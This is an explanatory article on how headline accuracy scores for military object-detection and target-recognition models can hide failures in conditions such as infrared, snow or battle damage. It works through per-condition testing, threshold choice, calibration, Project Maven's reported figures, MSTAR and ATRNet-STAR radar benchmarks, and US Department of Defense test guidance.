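# How aggregate detection accuracy hides failures in military computer-vision models, and the condition-specific tests that expose them

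## What a military detection model does and how it is scored

A detection model draws boxes around objects in an image and gives each box a class, such as "tank" or "person", and a confidence score. Armed forces run these models on images from drones, aircraft, vehicles and masts so that soldiers don't have to search every minute of video themselves. The drone or vehicle that carries the camera is called the platform, and the objects of interest are called targets. Military writers often call the task automatic target recognition. *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020), a paper on a Lockheed Martin system, treats this term as a synonym for what computer scientists call object detection and classification. The paper traces the field back to the search for enemy aircraft in radar data during the Second World War.

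Developers usually summarize a model's quality with its headline accuracy, a single score for the whole test set. That score can stay high while the model fails on infrared images or burnt-out vehicles, and the failure appears only when someone scores those images separately. Understanding either kind of score requires some knowledge of what scorers count.

### From frame to detections

Suppose a drone's camera captures two tanks and a van at the edge of a wood. Before the model processes the frame, the software resizes it to the model's input size. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight kinds of detector on non-public military footage, using an input size of 640 by 640 pixels. A frame 3,840 pixels wide shrinks sixfold at that size, so a van 60 pixels across becomes 10 pixels across.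 This shrinkage is part of why small targets are hard to detect.

The model next generates candidate boxes. *A Comparative Analysis of Object Detection Metrics with a Companion Open-Source Toolkit* (Padilla, Passos and colleagues, 2021) divides modern detectors into one-stage and two-stage designs. One-stage detectors, such as the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") series, are built for speed more than accuracy. They lay a grid over the image and predict boxes of several sizes and shapes for each cell, together with a class. Two-stage detectors propose a limited number of regions that may hold an object, then classify each region and adjust its edges.

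Candidate boxes usually outnumber the objects, and one tank may get five overlapping boxes. A step called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest confidence and deletes the others that overlap it heavily. It can also delete the box around a real target when two tanks are so close together that their boxes overlap. Detectors in the DETR family predict the whole set of objects at once and skip this step. Liezenga and colleagues tested two of them alongside six YOLO versions.

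The remaining boxes each have a class and a confidence between 0 and 1. For this frame, they might be tank 0.91, tank 0.62, truck 0.41 (actually a bush) and van 0.34. The user sets a threshold, and the system shows only the boxes above it. At 0.5, the operator sees only the two tanks. At 0.3, the van and the bush also appear. Lowering the threshold therefore recovers a target whose box had too little confidence, but not a target that never had a box.

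A model's calibration is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about nine in ten boxes with a confidence of 0.9 are right. A model may be well calibrated on images like its training data but poorly calibrated on others, so a confidence of 0.9 does not by itself establish that accuracy.

### Finding something and naming it

Detection, in the narrow sense, means finding that a vehicle is present, and recognition means determining that it is a T-72. Padilla and colleagues use "identification" for picking out an individual within a class, such as a particular pedestrian.

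The usual scoring rule combines detection and recognition. According to *What's in the Black Box?* (2022), a study of why detectors miss objects, a detection counts as correct only if both the box's position and its class are right. A well-placed box around a T-72 with the label "truck" therefore produces two errors, a false truck and a missed tank. If the testers merge all types into one class, "vehicle", both errors disappear even though the model has not improved.

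Liezenga and colleagues put T-62 and T-72 tanks, BMP-1 infantry fighting vehicles, armoured personnel carriers, self-propelled howitzers, cars and vans into a single "vehicle" class, because their models had learned from civilian images. They say that a human operator would still have to judge how threatening each vehicle is. *YOLOatr* (2025), which presents a recogniser for thermal infrared images, notes that most earlier studies cover detection alone. So the list of classes is the first thing to check when a score for "military detection" looks high.

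### Matching a box to the truth

Before anyone can score a model, annotators mark the correct boxes, known as the ground truth. A program then measures how well each predicted box matches the correct one, normally by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together.

For example, suppose a tank's true box is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, an area of 5,000 pixels, and the model draws a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 × 50 = 4,000 pixels and together cover 5,000 + 5,000 − 4,000 = 6,000, so the IoU is 4,000 / 6,000, or about 0.67. The model's box counts as a hit if the minimum IoU is 0.5, a common choice, but if the minimum is 0.75, it counts as a false detection and the tank counts as missed.

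A model can find a military vehicle and still get a low IoU. Liezenga and colleagues traced some of the poor scores in their test to gun barrels, which annotators had included in the true boxes but models with civilian training left out. If the barrel takes up 40 of the true box's 100 pixels, a perfect box around the rest of the tank has an IoU of only 0.6. They question whether that matters in an operation, where the main thing is that the model found the vehicle.

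The same box error lowers IoU more on very small targets. A box that sits two pixels too far right and two too low has an IoU of 0.89 on the 100-by-50 tank, but 0.29 on a target of 6 by 6 pixels. *Deep-NFA* (2023), which tests a detector on a public set of 427 infrared images with small targets, therefore accepts any overlap of at least 5%. This low threshold seems reasonable where the operator only needs to know where to look, but the resulting scores can't be compared with scores at 0.5.

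Only one detection per true object counts as correct, and duplicates count as errors. The rules differ on which detection gets the credit. *What's in the Black Box?* describes a rule under which a detection gets no credit for an object already matched to an earlier detection. Padilla, Netto and da Silva, in *A Survey on Performance Metrics for Object-Detection Algorithms*, give the credit to the box with the highest IoU.

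### Precision, recall and average precision

Matching leaves three counts. True positives are correct detections, false positives are wrong ones, and false negatives are real targets without a correct detection. Two ratios follow:

- Precision = true positives / all detections, the share of the model's detections that are real targets.
- Recall = true positives / all real targets, the share of real targets that the model finds.

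The survey by Padilla and colleagues works through a small case with 15 real objects of one class in seven images, 24 detections and a minimum IoU of 0.3. Moving the confidence threshold through their list gives these values:

| Lowest confidence kept | Detections | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 2 | 67% | 13% |
| 50% | 13 | 5 | 38% | 33% |
| 48% | 14 | 6 | 43% | 40% |
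| 14% (all kept) | 24 | 7 | 29% | 47% |

Plotting precision against recall for every possible threshold gives the precision-recall curve. A good detector holds its precision as recall rises. Average precision (AP) compresses the curve into the area beneath it. The raw curve zigzags, so the scorer first smooths it: at each level of recall, the program takes the highest precision that the detector reaches at that level or any higher one. In the example the area is then

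1 × 0.067 + 0.667 × 0.067 + 0.429 × 0.267 + 0.304 × 0.067 = 0.246,

or 24.6%. Each term is a precision multiplied by the stretch of recall over which it holds. The sum stops at a recall of 47%, because the detector never finds the other eight objects at any threshold, and that missing stretch adds nothing.

An older method samples the curve at 11 evenly spaced levels of recall and gives 26.8% for the same detections. The order of tied detections also affects the score. Two detections in the example share the top confidence of 95%, one right and one wrong, and the authors point out that no common rule decides which comes first. Putting the wrong one first would lower the AP from 24.6% to about 22.3%. A sample this small exaggerates the effect, but the authors are right that published scores can't be properly compared unless papers state the method, which they often leave out.

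Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of the AP values over all classes. Each class counts equally, however many examples the test set contains, so an AP of 90% for trucks and 30% for tanks gives an mAP of 60%. The name of the measure should include the minimum IoU, because the choice of minimum can nearly halve the score. "mAP@0.5" uses a minimum of 0.5. "mAP@0.5:0.95", which comes from COCO, a large public benchmark of everyday photographs, averages the results for ten minimums from 0.5 to 0.95 and so rewards tightly fitting boxes. In tests by Liezenga and colleagues, the largest version of RT-DETR, without any extra training, scored 29.3% at 0.5 and 15.9% over the stricter range on the same military footage.

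AP also summarises performance across all thresholds, but a system in the field runs at one, which someone has to choose. *SULAND v2* (2026), a benchmark for finding surface landmines from drones and ground robots, uses the threshold with the highest F1 score on validation images that resemble the training data. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and in the worked example it peaks at 0.41, at a threshold of 48%. The benchmark then reports precision and recall at the chosen threshold separately for familiar images and for images under domain shift, meaning images that differ from the training data. Using the same threshold for both is closer to field use, because operators rarely have labelled images of upcoming conditions from which to set a new one.

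### Why plain accuracy does not work, and what false alarms add

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right. It suits a model that sorts cropped pictures of single objects, but not a detector, which is also right everywhere it correctly draws no box. Those places can't be sensibly counted. Padilla and colleagues call their number infinite, and *Object Detection Leaderboard*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, gives the same reason for leaving them out. Even with corners restricted to whole pixels, a 640-by-640 image has room for about 42 billion different boxes. If each empty box counted as a correct decision, a model that never detected anything would score above 99.99% on an image containing many tanks.

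Precision and recall avoid the problem by not counting the places the model correctly marks as empty. However, precision depends on how common targets are in the test set. Suppose a model runs on 1,000 images with one vehicle in each, finds 900 of the vehicles and draws 50 false boxes. Its recall is 90% and its precision is 95%. Suppose the same model then runs on a drone over nearly empty countryside, analysing one frame per second. At the same rate of one false box per 20 images, the operator gets 180 false alarms an hour. If a single real vehicle comes into view for ten frames and the model finds it in nine, precision over that hour is about 5%.

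For this reason testers also report a false-alarm rate, which is the number of wrong detections per image, per hour of video or per area searched. The hourly rate affects how long an operator will keep trusting the alerts, and a rate per square kilometre suits searches of wide-area imagery. Testers need to state their counting rule here too, because one bush can trigger a false box in a hundred successive frames, which could count as a hundred false alarms or one.

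For small infrared targets, the survey *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) defines the probability of detection as the fraction of true targets found, which is the same as recall, and warns that it ignores false positives. The survey's false-alarm rate divides the total area of the false detections by the number of pixels in the image. One false patch of 900 pixels therefore counts as much as a hundred patches of 9 pixels, although the hundred would waste far more of an operator's time. The survey also lists the number of false detections per frame, which avoids this distortion.

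Without a false-alarm rate, a high accuracy score is little guide to how useful a model will be in practice. *YOLOatr* reports up to 99.6% accuracy on thermal images of vehicles at distances of up to 5,000 metres, but states among its limitations that it did not compare accuracy with the false-alarm rate. The model may be very good, but the accuracy figure doesn't show how often it would report a vehicle where there is none.

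### Who uses and tests these models

The US Army uses the term aided target recognition (AiTR) for systems that detect targets but leave the decision to a soldier. Lafontaine (2025), in *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS*, an Army public-affairs article, describes small drones that launched, searched an area and passed detected targets to soldiers during an exercise at Fort Irwin in California. The programme's lead told Lafontaine that AiTR had "not yet been fielded". This presumably refers to small drones, because the U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center modernizes Army's countermine mission at Sandhills Project* reports that the same centre fielded AiTR in Iraq and Afghanistan. More recently, the trade outlet ExecutiveGov reported that the centre had tried AiTR with an operational unit and planned a live flight test with the Army's Aviation and Missile Center at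 Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. It also reported that the Army trains the models on targets from "a range of environments" so that they can find hidden or camouflaged targets in degraded conditions.

Ukraine has the largest supply of real footage. *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine) describes a secure environment, built on software from the US company Palantir, where approved Ukrainian firms can train and test models. Its first datasets are visual and thermal images of aerial targets, including Shahed-type attack drones. In a later announcement, *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*, the ministry claims that the data span different weather, times of day and sensors, and that real-world data significantly improve recognition, but it gives no figure for the improvement. A separate platform, Avengers Labs, offers five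 million frames from combat sorties, according to *Ukraine’s new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames* (Euromaidan Press). *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Ukraine also opened a portal giving allied governments and defence companies more than two million hours of drone video.

Private firms also sell such footage. The chief executive of Enabled Intelligence, a data-labelling company in Virginia, says in DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* that the company's new collection holds over half a million hours of labelled footage and covers "every weather condition, every terrain type". He did not disclose where the footage came from.

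None of these accounts of the Army programme, the Dataroom or the Enabled Intelligence library gives a detection score, overall or by condition. The claims of variety may well be true, but they describe only the data. Half a million hours of footage could include very little snow, and even plentiful snow footage would not show how well a model performs on it.

Published research offers somewhat more. Liezenga and colleagues split their results by target size and by aerial or ground view, but not by weather. All their aerial footage came from one site in France, and all their ground footage came from Norway. *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (2026) compares scores for greyscale, thermal, night-vision and obscured images, with the highest mAP on night vision and greyscale. But a separate model was trained on each kind of image,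 so the comparison does not show how one model would perform on all four. Outsiders have little data for running their own tests. *Z-FPV-v1*, a public dataset that its makers recommend for studying low light, thermal images and compression, consists of war footage reposted on social media and covers a single class of small drone.

### The six conditions

Six conditions in particular can pull a model's results away from its headline accuracy.

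- Infrared cameras record heat where daylight cameras record reflected light, so the same tank can look quite different in the two kinds of image.
- Fog, smoke, distance and partial cover reduce how much of the target reaches the sensor.
- Terrain changes the background, and a model that has learned to associate tanks with open fields may miss them in a town or in snow.
- Damage changes the target itself, through burning, missing parts or a turret lying beside the hull.
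- Compression, transmission faults, re-recording and overlays degrade footage after the light has reached the sensor.
- A single camera type or platform can supply so much of the data that the score mostly describes that one source.

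## How an average hides a weak condition

A condition slice is a part of the test set that shares one condition, such as all the infrared images. Overall recall is each slice's recall multiplied by its share of the targets, added up over the slices:

overall recall = (share of slice 1 × recall on slice 1) + (share of slice 2 × recall on slice 2) + …

Suppose a test set has 900 targets in daylight images and 100 in infrared images. A model finds 95% of the daylight targets, which is 855, and 40% of the infrared targets, which is 40. Its overall recall is 895 out of 1,000, or 89.5%. If the test set had 500 targets of each kind and the model found the same percentages, its overall recall would fall to 67.5% solely because the mix of targets changed.

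If the model found no infrared targets, its score on the original set would only drop to 85.5%. A slice that holds a share *w* of the targets can have zero recall whenever overall recall is 1 − *w* or less. For example, if overall recall is 89.5% and a tenth of the targets are infrared, the model could still be missing every infrared target, because 99.4% recall in daylight and 0% in infrared would give the same average.

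These weights also affect which improvements developers make. Raising daylight recall by 2 points adds 1.8 points to the headline score, as much as raising infrared recall by 18 points. A developer who chooses between versions by the headline score therefore has little reason to work on infrared. Training can also neglect a rare condition without anyone intending it. Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, point out that a learning algorithm may concentrate its errors on a rare group because that gives higher overall accuracy. Their example is a rare but aggressive type of lung cancer.

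The formula works only if the slices don't overlap. A thermal image of a snowy field belongs to both the infrared slice and the snow slice, so adding the two would count its targets twice. Testers can avoid this by dividing the set into separate groups, such as infrared with snow and infrared without snow, but each added condition makes the groups smaller and their scores less certain.

Overall precision is also a weighted average, but each slice's weight is its share of the model's detections. Suppose the model in the example draws 900 boxes in daylight, 855 of them right, and 50 in infrared, 40 of them right. Its overall precision is 94.2%. Infrared gets only about 5% of the weight, even though it holds 10% of the targets, because the model draws so few boxes there.

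### Rankings that reverse

Comparing two models' overall detection rates can rank the worse model higher if their test sets contain different mixes of conditions. Suppose model X finds 90% of targets by day and 50% by night, and its developer tests it on 900 day targets and 100 night targets. Model Y finds 95% by day and 60% by night, and its developer tests it on 200 day targets and 800 night targets. Model X scores 86% overall and model Y scores 67%, even though Y is better both by day and by night.

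| | Day recall | Night recall | On 900 day, 100 night | On 200 day, 800 night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 50% | 86% | 58% |
| Y | 95% | 60% | 91.5% | 67% |

The developers publish 86% for X and 67% for Y. A buyer would conclude that X is far better, although Y is better both by day and by night. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

The reversal can't happen to recall when both models are tested on the same targets, because each slice then has the same weight for both models. Y's overall lead is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 5.5 points on the first set and 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 9 points on the second. If Y leads in every slice, every term in the sum is positive, so Y leads overall whatever the mix.

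Precision lacks this protection, because each model's own detections determine how much each condition counts. Suppose two models run on the same images. In the first, 855 of 900 daylight boxes and 10 of 20 infrared boxes are correct. In the second, 864 of 900 daylight boxes and 90 of 150 infrared boxes are correct. The second model has higher precision in daylight (96% against 95%) and in infrared (60% against 50%), but lower overall precision (90.9% against 94.0%). Its overall precision is lower because it produces far more boxes on the harder infrared images, where it also finds nine times as many targets.

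Even on a shared test set, the ranking of two models can also depend on the mix of conditions if each model leads in a different one. The model from the first example, the specialist, detects 95% of targets in daylight and 40% in infrared. A second model, the all-rounder, detects 90% in daylight and 70% in infrared. On the 900/100 set, the specialist scores higher, 89.5% to 88%. On an even mix, the all-rounder scores higher, 80% to 67.5%. The two tie when infrared makes up one seventh of the targets, about 14%, so a modest increase in the infrared share of the 900/100 set would reverse the ranking.

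### Why mean average precision hides more

mAP gives each class equal weight, but it does not balance the conditions within a class. If nine in ten tanks in the test set appear in daylight, the AP for tanks mostly reflects performance in daylight. If the same is true of trucks, averaging the two classes does not correct the imbalance.

mAP also pools confidence scores. To calculate the AP for tanks, the scorer puts every tank detection from every slice into one list, ordered by confidence. Suppose all 1,000 targets in the first example are tanks. In daylight the model draws 855 correct boxes and no false ones. In infrared it draws 200 boxes, and every fifth one down the list is correct. Scored separately, its AP is 95% in daylight and 40% × 20% = 8% in infrared. The pooled AP depends on where the infrared boxes fall in the joint list:

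| Confidence of the infrared boxes | Daylight AP | Infrared AP | Pooled AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All below the daylight boxes | 95% | 8% | 89.2% |
| All above the daylight boxes | 95% | 8% | 75.9% |

When the infrared boxes rank last, 855 correct boxes precede the first false one and precision is still 85% at the bottom of the list, so the 160 false alarms barely affect AP. When the infrared boxes rank first, the same false alarms lower precision at every position below them. Averaging the two slices' APs, weighted by their share of targets, would give 86.3%, and the pooled AP can be higher or lower than that. A new version of a model can therefore gain 13 points of AP without ranking the boxes any better within either slice.

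Calculating AP separately for each class in each slice removes both problems, but the result still doesn't show what the operator sees at the threshold in use.

### One threshold for every condition

Suppose another model places its infrared boxes well but gives them low confidence, perhaps because most of its training images came from daylight cameras. Its results on 900 daylight and 100 infrared targets might look like this:

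| Threshold | Daylight found | Daylight false boxes | Infrared found | Infrared false boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 855 | 45 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 873 | 600 | 80 | 20 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the model works well in daylight but misses 95 of 100 infrared targets. At 0.25, it works well in infrared but gives the operator 600 false boxes in daylight. *SULAND v2*, which covers landmine detection, uses the threshold with the highest F1 score. A tester who did the same here would choose 0.5, where F1 over the whole set is 0.90, compared with 0.74 at 0.25. The report would then give an overall recall of 86% and a precision of 95%, neither of which reveals the infrared failure.

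Separate thresholds solve the problem here. With a threshold of 0.5 for daylight and 0.25 for infrared, the model finds 935 targets and draws 65 false boxes, so recall and precision are both 93.5%. This works because each image is labelled with the camera that took it. Images have no such label for fog or battle damage, so the system would need another model to recognise the condition, and that model could also be wrong.

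The infrared AP in this example is at least 64%, since the model reaches 80% recall at 80% precision. A tester who looked only at AP might well pass the model. Measuring recall and false alarms for each slice at the threshold operators will use would expose the failure.

### Calibration in each slice

A model's calibration, the match between its stated confidence and how often it is right, can also look perfect overall but be badly wrong in one condition. For example, a model might draw 1,000 boxes with a confidence of 0.8, 900 in daylight images and 100 in infrared. If 774 of the daylight boxes and 26 of the infrared boxes are right, the total is 800, exactly the 80% that the confidence implies. But when an operator sees a box marked 0.8 in an infrared image, the chance that it is right is about one in four.

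Tosh and Hsu describe two standards from research on fairness. Multiaccuracy requires the average prediction in each group to be close to the average outcome. Multicalibration, which is stricter, requires this at each confidence level within each group. Suppose half of a detector's infrared boxes have a confidence of 0.9, half have 0.3, and 60% of each half are right. The average confidence is 0.6, which matches the average outcome, so the detector satisfies multiaccuracy, but its scores don't help in deciding which infrared boxes to trust.

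A single threshold would also be easier to defend if confidence scores were calibrated within each condition. A cut-off of 0.5 would then keep only boxes with at least an even chance of being correct in every condition.

### The Project Maven figures

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 to search drone video automatically and grew into a system for choosing and striking targets. Bloomberg published accuracy figures for it in 2024, which York (2024) repeated in the Kyiv Independent article *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while the algorithm's accuracy was closer to 60% and fell to 30% in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also cites Bloomberg for the 84% and 60% figures and attributes the higher one to human analysts working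 with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used Maven in live-fire exercises.

The algorithm had to identify a tank according to York and "objects" according to DeepLearning.AI. Neither account gives the person or document behind the numbers, the size of the test, the false-alarm rate or the share of snow images.

Without the share of targets that were in snow, the figures can't show how much snow matters. If the 60% covers all images and a tenth of the targets were in snow, the formula gives about 63% for the rest. If half were in snow, it gives 90%. The 60% might also exclude snow altogether.

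The comparison with soldiers has a similar weakness, because it's fair only if people and algorithm worked on the same images under the same rules. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, warns that researchers often treat "human accuracy" as whatever number an improvised test produces. It cites a 1991 paper that measured human error on one set of handwritten digits three times and got 2.5%, 1.51% and 2.37%. The gap between 84% and 60% is much wider than the spread among those results, so soldiers probably were better on the images tested, but by how much is uncertain.

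"Snow" also mixes two causes. Falling snow reduces visibility, while snow on the ground changes the background and may cover part of the target. A civilian study, *A Search and Detection Autonomous Drone System* (2022), gives some idea of how to separate them. It tested the detection of people in drone images with varying amounts of snow on the ground, then added simulated snowflakes to the images. Accuracy fell from 73.1% to 58.2% for a simple neural network, and from 94.3% to 89.7% for ResNet, a deeper standard design. Because the flakes were added to existing images, these drops reflect visibility more than background. They come from simulated snow and civilian targets, so they can't explain Maven's 30%, but they show that the same flakes can lower one model's accuracy by about three times as many percentage points as another's.

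In an early trial of Maven in the Middle East, the software correctly identified people, cars and buildings about 60% of the time, and about 80% after just over a week of updates, according to an account on the drone news site UAS Vision. These figures can't be meaningfully compared with the 60% from 2024 to show that Maven got worse, because the early trial used video from one type of small drone and covered different objects.

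The later figures come from *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson, as reported in two reviews. *Point, click, destroy* (2026) reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. It also mentions trouble with Ukrainian snow and with tanks that had lost their turrets, without giving rates, and says that Maven still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after its deployment in Ukraine. The other review, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), reports that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong. That is a precision below 50%, but the "success rates" in the first review may be recall or something else.

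More recent official figures are hard to find. Kraus notes that the programme has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), the Pentagon and Palantir, Maven's main contractor, declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war with Iran. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, cites Maven in a report on military AI and describes many claims about the technology's effectiveness as untested. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate, but the investigation is about civilian harm and doesn't measure detection.

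The 2024 figures are best treated as a record of past performance. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study based on interviews with soldiers and contractors, describes a 90-day cycle of development and testing. Soldiers said that an algorithm's performance had dropped as the weather changed, and that they then worked with the developers to improve it across different conditions. If that cycle has continued, Maven has gone through about ten rounds since York's article. Snow may no longer be a serious problem for Maven, but no public figure shows whether it is.

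### When the average is the right number

Overall recall is useful when a force knows what mix of conditions it will meet and every error is equally serious. Recall on that mix is then the share of targets the model can be expected to find, and two models with the same average are equally useful, even if their recall varies differently across conditions. Anyone with the recall for each slice can calculate the average for any mix by changing the weights, without running the model again.

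Fixed cameras probably come closest to meeting the first requirement. A border post has a record of how many hours of darkness, fog and snow its camera operates in each year. Even there, the model's overall recall depends on the period measured. Suppose a model finds 90% of targets in clear conditions and 30% in snow, and a fifth of the year's targets appear in snow. Its recall over the year is 78%. If nine tenths of January's targets appear in snow, its recall for that month is 36%.

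Forces that deploy abroad are much less likely to know what mix of conditions they will face. The DeepLearning.AI article reports that Maven's training data emphasised deserts and that its success rate dropped elsewhere, and the drop between Afghanistan and the Philippines followed the same pattern. Even when testers know where a force is going, they may not have suitable images. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO, notes that operational military data are of lower quality and cover far fewer environments than data from well-represented civilian fields.

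An opponent can also change how often a detector faces each condition. One who learns that the detector misses vehicles in fog has a reason to move them in fog, which then makes up a larger share of cases than in any past record. If the opponent could choose conditions freely, expected recall would equal recall in the worst condition. Opponents can't produce fog at will, so expected recall lies somewhere between the average and the worst case.

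Judging a model only by its worst slice could penalize it for conditions that are hard for every model. Tosh and Hsu study a standard that instead compares a model's error in each group with that of the best available model for that group. By this standard, a recall of 40% in dense fog might be acceptable if no other model does better, but the same recall in infrared would be poor if another model reached 70%.

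Errors are even less likely to be equally harmful than the mix of conditions is to be known. *Do You See What I See?* (2022), a study of automated content analysis, argues that a system can be right 999 times in 1,000 and still do extreme harm with its one error. Military errors also vary widely in severity. Missing a missile launcher is worse than missing a supply truck, and a false detection on a school bus is worse than one on a rock.

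Even a small difference in how much misses matter can change the choice between the specialist and the all-rounder. On the set with 900 daylight and 100 infrared targets, the specialist misses 45 in daylight and 60 in infrared, a total of 105. The all-rounder misses 90 and 30, a total of 120, so the specialist is better if all misses matter equally. The all-rounder is better if an infrared miss matters more than 1.5 times as much as a daylight miss. Vehicles that move at night to avoid detection could easily be that much more important to find.

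## How a condition-by-condition test is designed

Engineers were testing target recognition one condition at a time as early as the radar trials of the 1990s. A US programme called Moving and Stationary Target Recognition (MSTAR) used synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes collected along a flight path into an image and works at night and through cloud. Tests under standard operating conditions use images much like the training images. Extended operating conditions add the kinds of change that a battlefield would bring. Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996), in *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, list them:

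- depression angle, which is how steeply the radar looks down, and the side from which it sees the target
- squint angle, which is how far the radar looks forward or back instead of straight out to the side
- articulation, such as a turned turret, and configuration, such as added fuel barrels
- partial cover, including layover, where a tall object seems to lean towards the radar and overlaps the target
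- differences between vehicles of the same type

Keydel and colleagues pointed out that a program that compares new images with stored examples can handle only the situations those examples cover. They preferred programs that predict how a target would look in a new situation. Today's detection models also learn from examples, so they have a milder form of the same limitation.

### The MSTAR data and its successors

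*The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, by Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross, describes the public part of the MSTAR data. It holds 17,096 small images, each cut out around one object, from flights in Alabama in 1995 and Florida in 1996. The images show 11 types of object at depression angles of roughly 15, 17, 30 and 45 degrees. They include eleven different T-72s and three different BMP-2s, but only one example of each of the other nine types. A tester can therefore check whether a program recognises a T-72 that it wasn't trained on, but can't run the same check for types with only one example, such as the T-62.

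Wise and colleagues also defined ten test missions of 120 images each. The easiest shows ordinary T-72s among patches of grass and forest. The hardest mixes several kinds of combat vehicle with small buildings, a truck and a bulldozer. Ross and Mossing (1999) report in *MSTAR evaluation methodology* that independent evaluators had already tested the programme's algorithms regularly over three years.

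The best-known MSTAR test is also one of the easiest. A model trains on images taken at 17 degrees and is tested on images taken at 15 degrees. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, got 99.1% this way with a modern network. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) uses a harder version, with training images taken at 17 degrees and test images at 15, 30 and 45. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) counts more than 50 different MSTAR set-ups, so the phrase "extended operating conditions" means little unless a paper specifies which ones it used.

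*ATRNet-STAR* also presents a newer set of radar images, of 40 types of civilian vehicle, with a separate test for each kind of change. These are the results for SARATR-X, a model that its developers first trained on a large collection of radar images:

| Change between training and test | Training images | Correct type | Detection, mAP@0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random split) | 68,091 | 96.4% | 95.5% |
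| Radar frequency band | 27,711 | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| Polarisation of the radar waves | 24,361 | 84.6% | 75.3% |
| Steeper depression angle | 24,361 | 39.9% | 33.3% |
| Side from which the radar sees the vehicle | 18,636 | 26.4% | 22.9% |
| Scene | 19,584 | 19.5% | 20.4% |

The harder tests also have much less training data than the random split, which may account for part of each drop. But the polarisation and depression tests have the same number of training images, and their scores for naming the vehicle differ by 45 points, so the angle clearly matters far more than the polarisation. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) suggests that models may rely on correlations that hold in one dataset but not under other conditions, which could explain drops like these.

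### US guidance and test software

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* took effect on December 9, 2024. It covers operational testing, which judges a system in the conditions of its intended use. It focuses on models that learn from labelled examples, as detection models do, and excludes generative AI. Developers use training data to build the model and validation data to tune it, and they share a test set with testers. Testers also keep an independent test set that developers never see. This set must represent real operations and include examples unlike the training data. The manual says that it should grow until it covers the operational conditions "with statistical significance", but that passage doesn't give a number of images. The manual also says that updates are expected, so it may have changed by late 2026. The current version is on the department's directives website.

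*Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Jordan and Sparrow, 2025) explains that manuals state the requirements and guidebooks supply the detail. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in the input can alter the output and partly because developers change the systems so often. Testers therefore have to choose which conditions to test. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) followed in September. After the department changed its name, the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering's *DT&E of Software Guidebook* still listed the AI guidebook among the available guidance.

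The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) also has a programme for shared test software, the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC). Kitware, which builds some of the software, says on its *CDAO JATIC* page that defence programmes otherwise develop their own tools, with few guarantees that these will work together.

Kitware's Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) alters existing test images to imitate other conditions. NRTK's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision* argues that collecting images of every condition is too expensive and sometimes impossible, and that ordinary image-editing libraries ignore the physics of particular sensors. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) describes NRTK's methods as based on sensor models. The worked examples in NRTK's *Testing & Evaluation Guides with MAITE* include extreme illumination. MAITE,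 a JATIC toolbox, scores models in a standard way across a set of conditions. According to OpenTeams, another tool, DataEval, finds duplicate images and measures how far operational data differ from training data.

With such tools, a tester could darken the same 500 images in ten steps and find the step at which recall drops below an acceptable level. But a simulated effect may not look like the real one. *ATRNet-STAR* notes that researchers usually simulate partial cover in radar images by setting some pixels to zero, which doesn't match the real cover in its own images. Simulation is a cheap way to find likely weaknesses, but passing a test with simulated fog is weak evidence that a model will work in real fog.

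### Defining and labelling the conditions

Each condition needs levels that two people would assign in the same way. "Poor visibility" is too vague. For fog, a tester might define levels by the farthest distance at which a person can make out a vehicle: over 5 km, 2 to 5 km, 1 to 2 km and under 1 km.

Levels that are too broad hide failures just as a headline score does. Shaya trained networks on some depression angles of the *ATRNet-STAR* data and tested them on others. Mean accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. A single slice called "unfamiliar angle" would have averaged these results into one figure. Every network trained on 230 images per vehicle type, so the amount of data can't explain the differences. Spreading those images over more training angles did not help.

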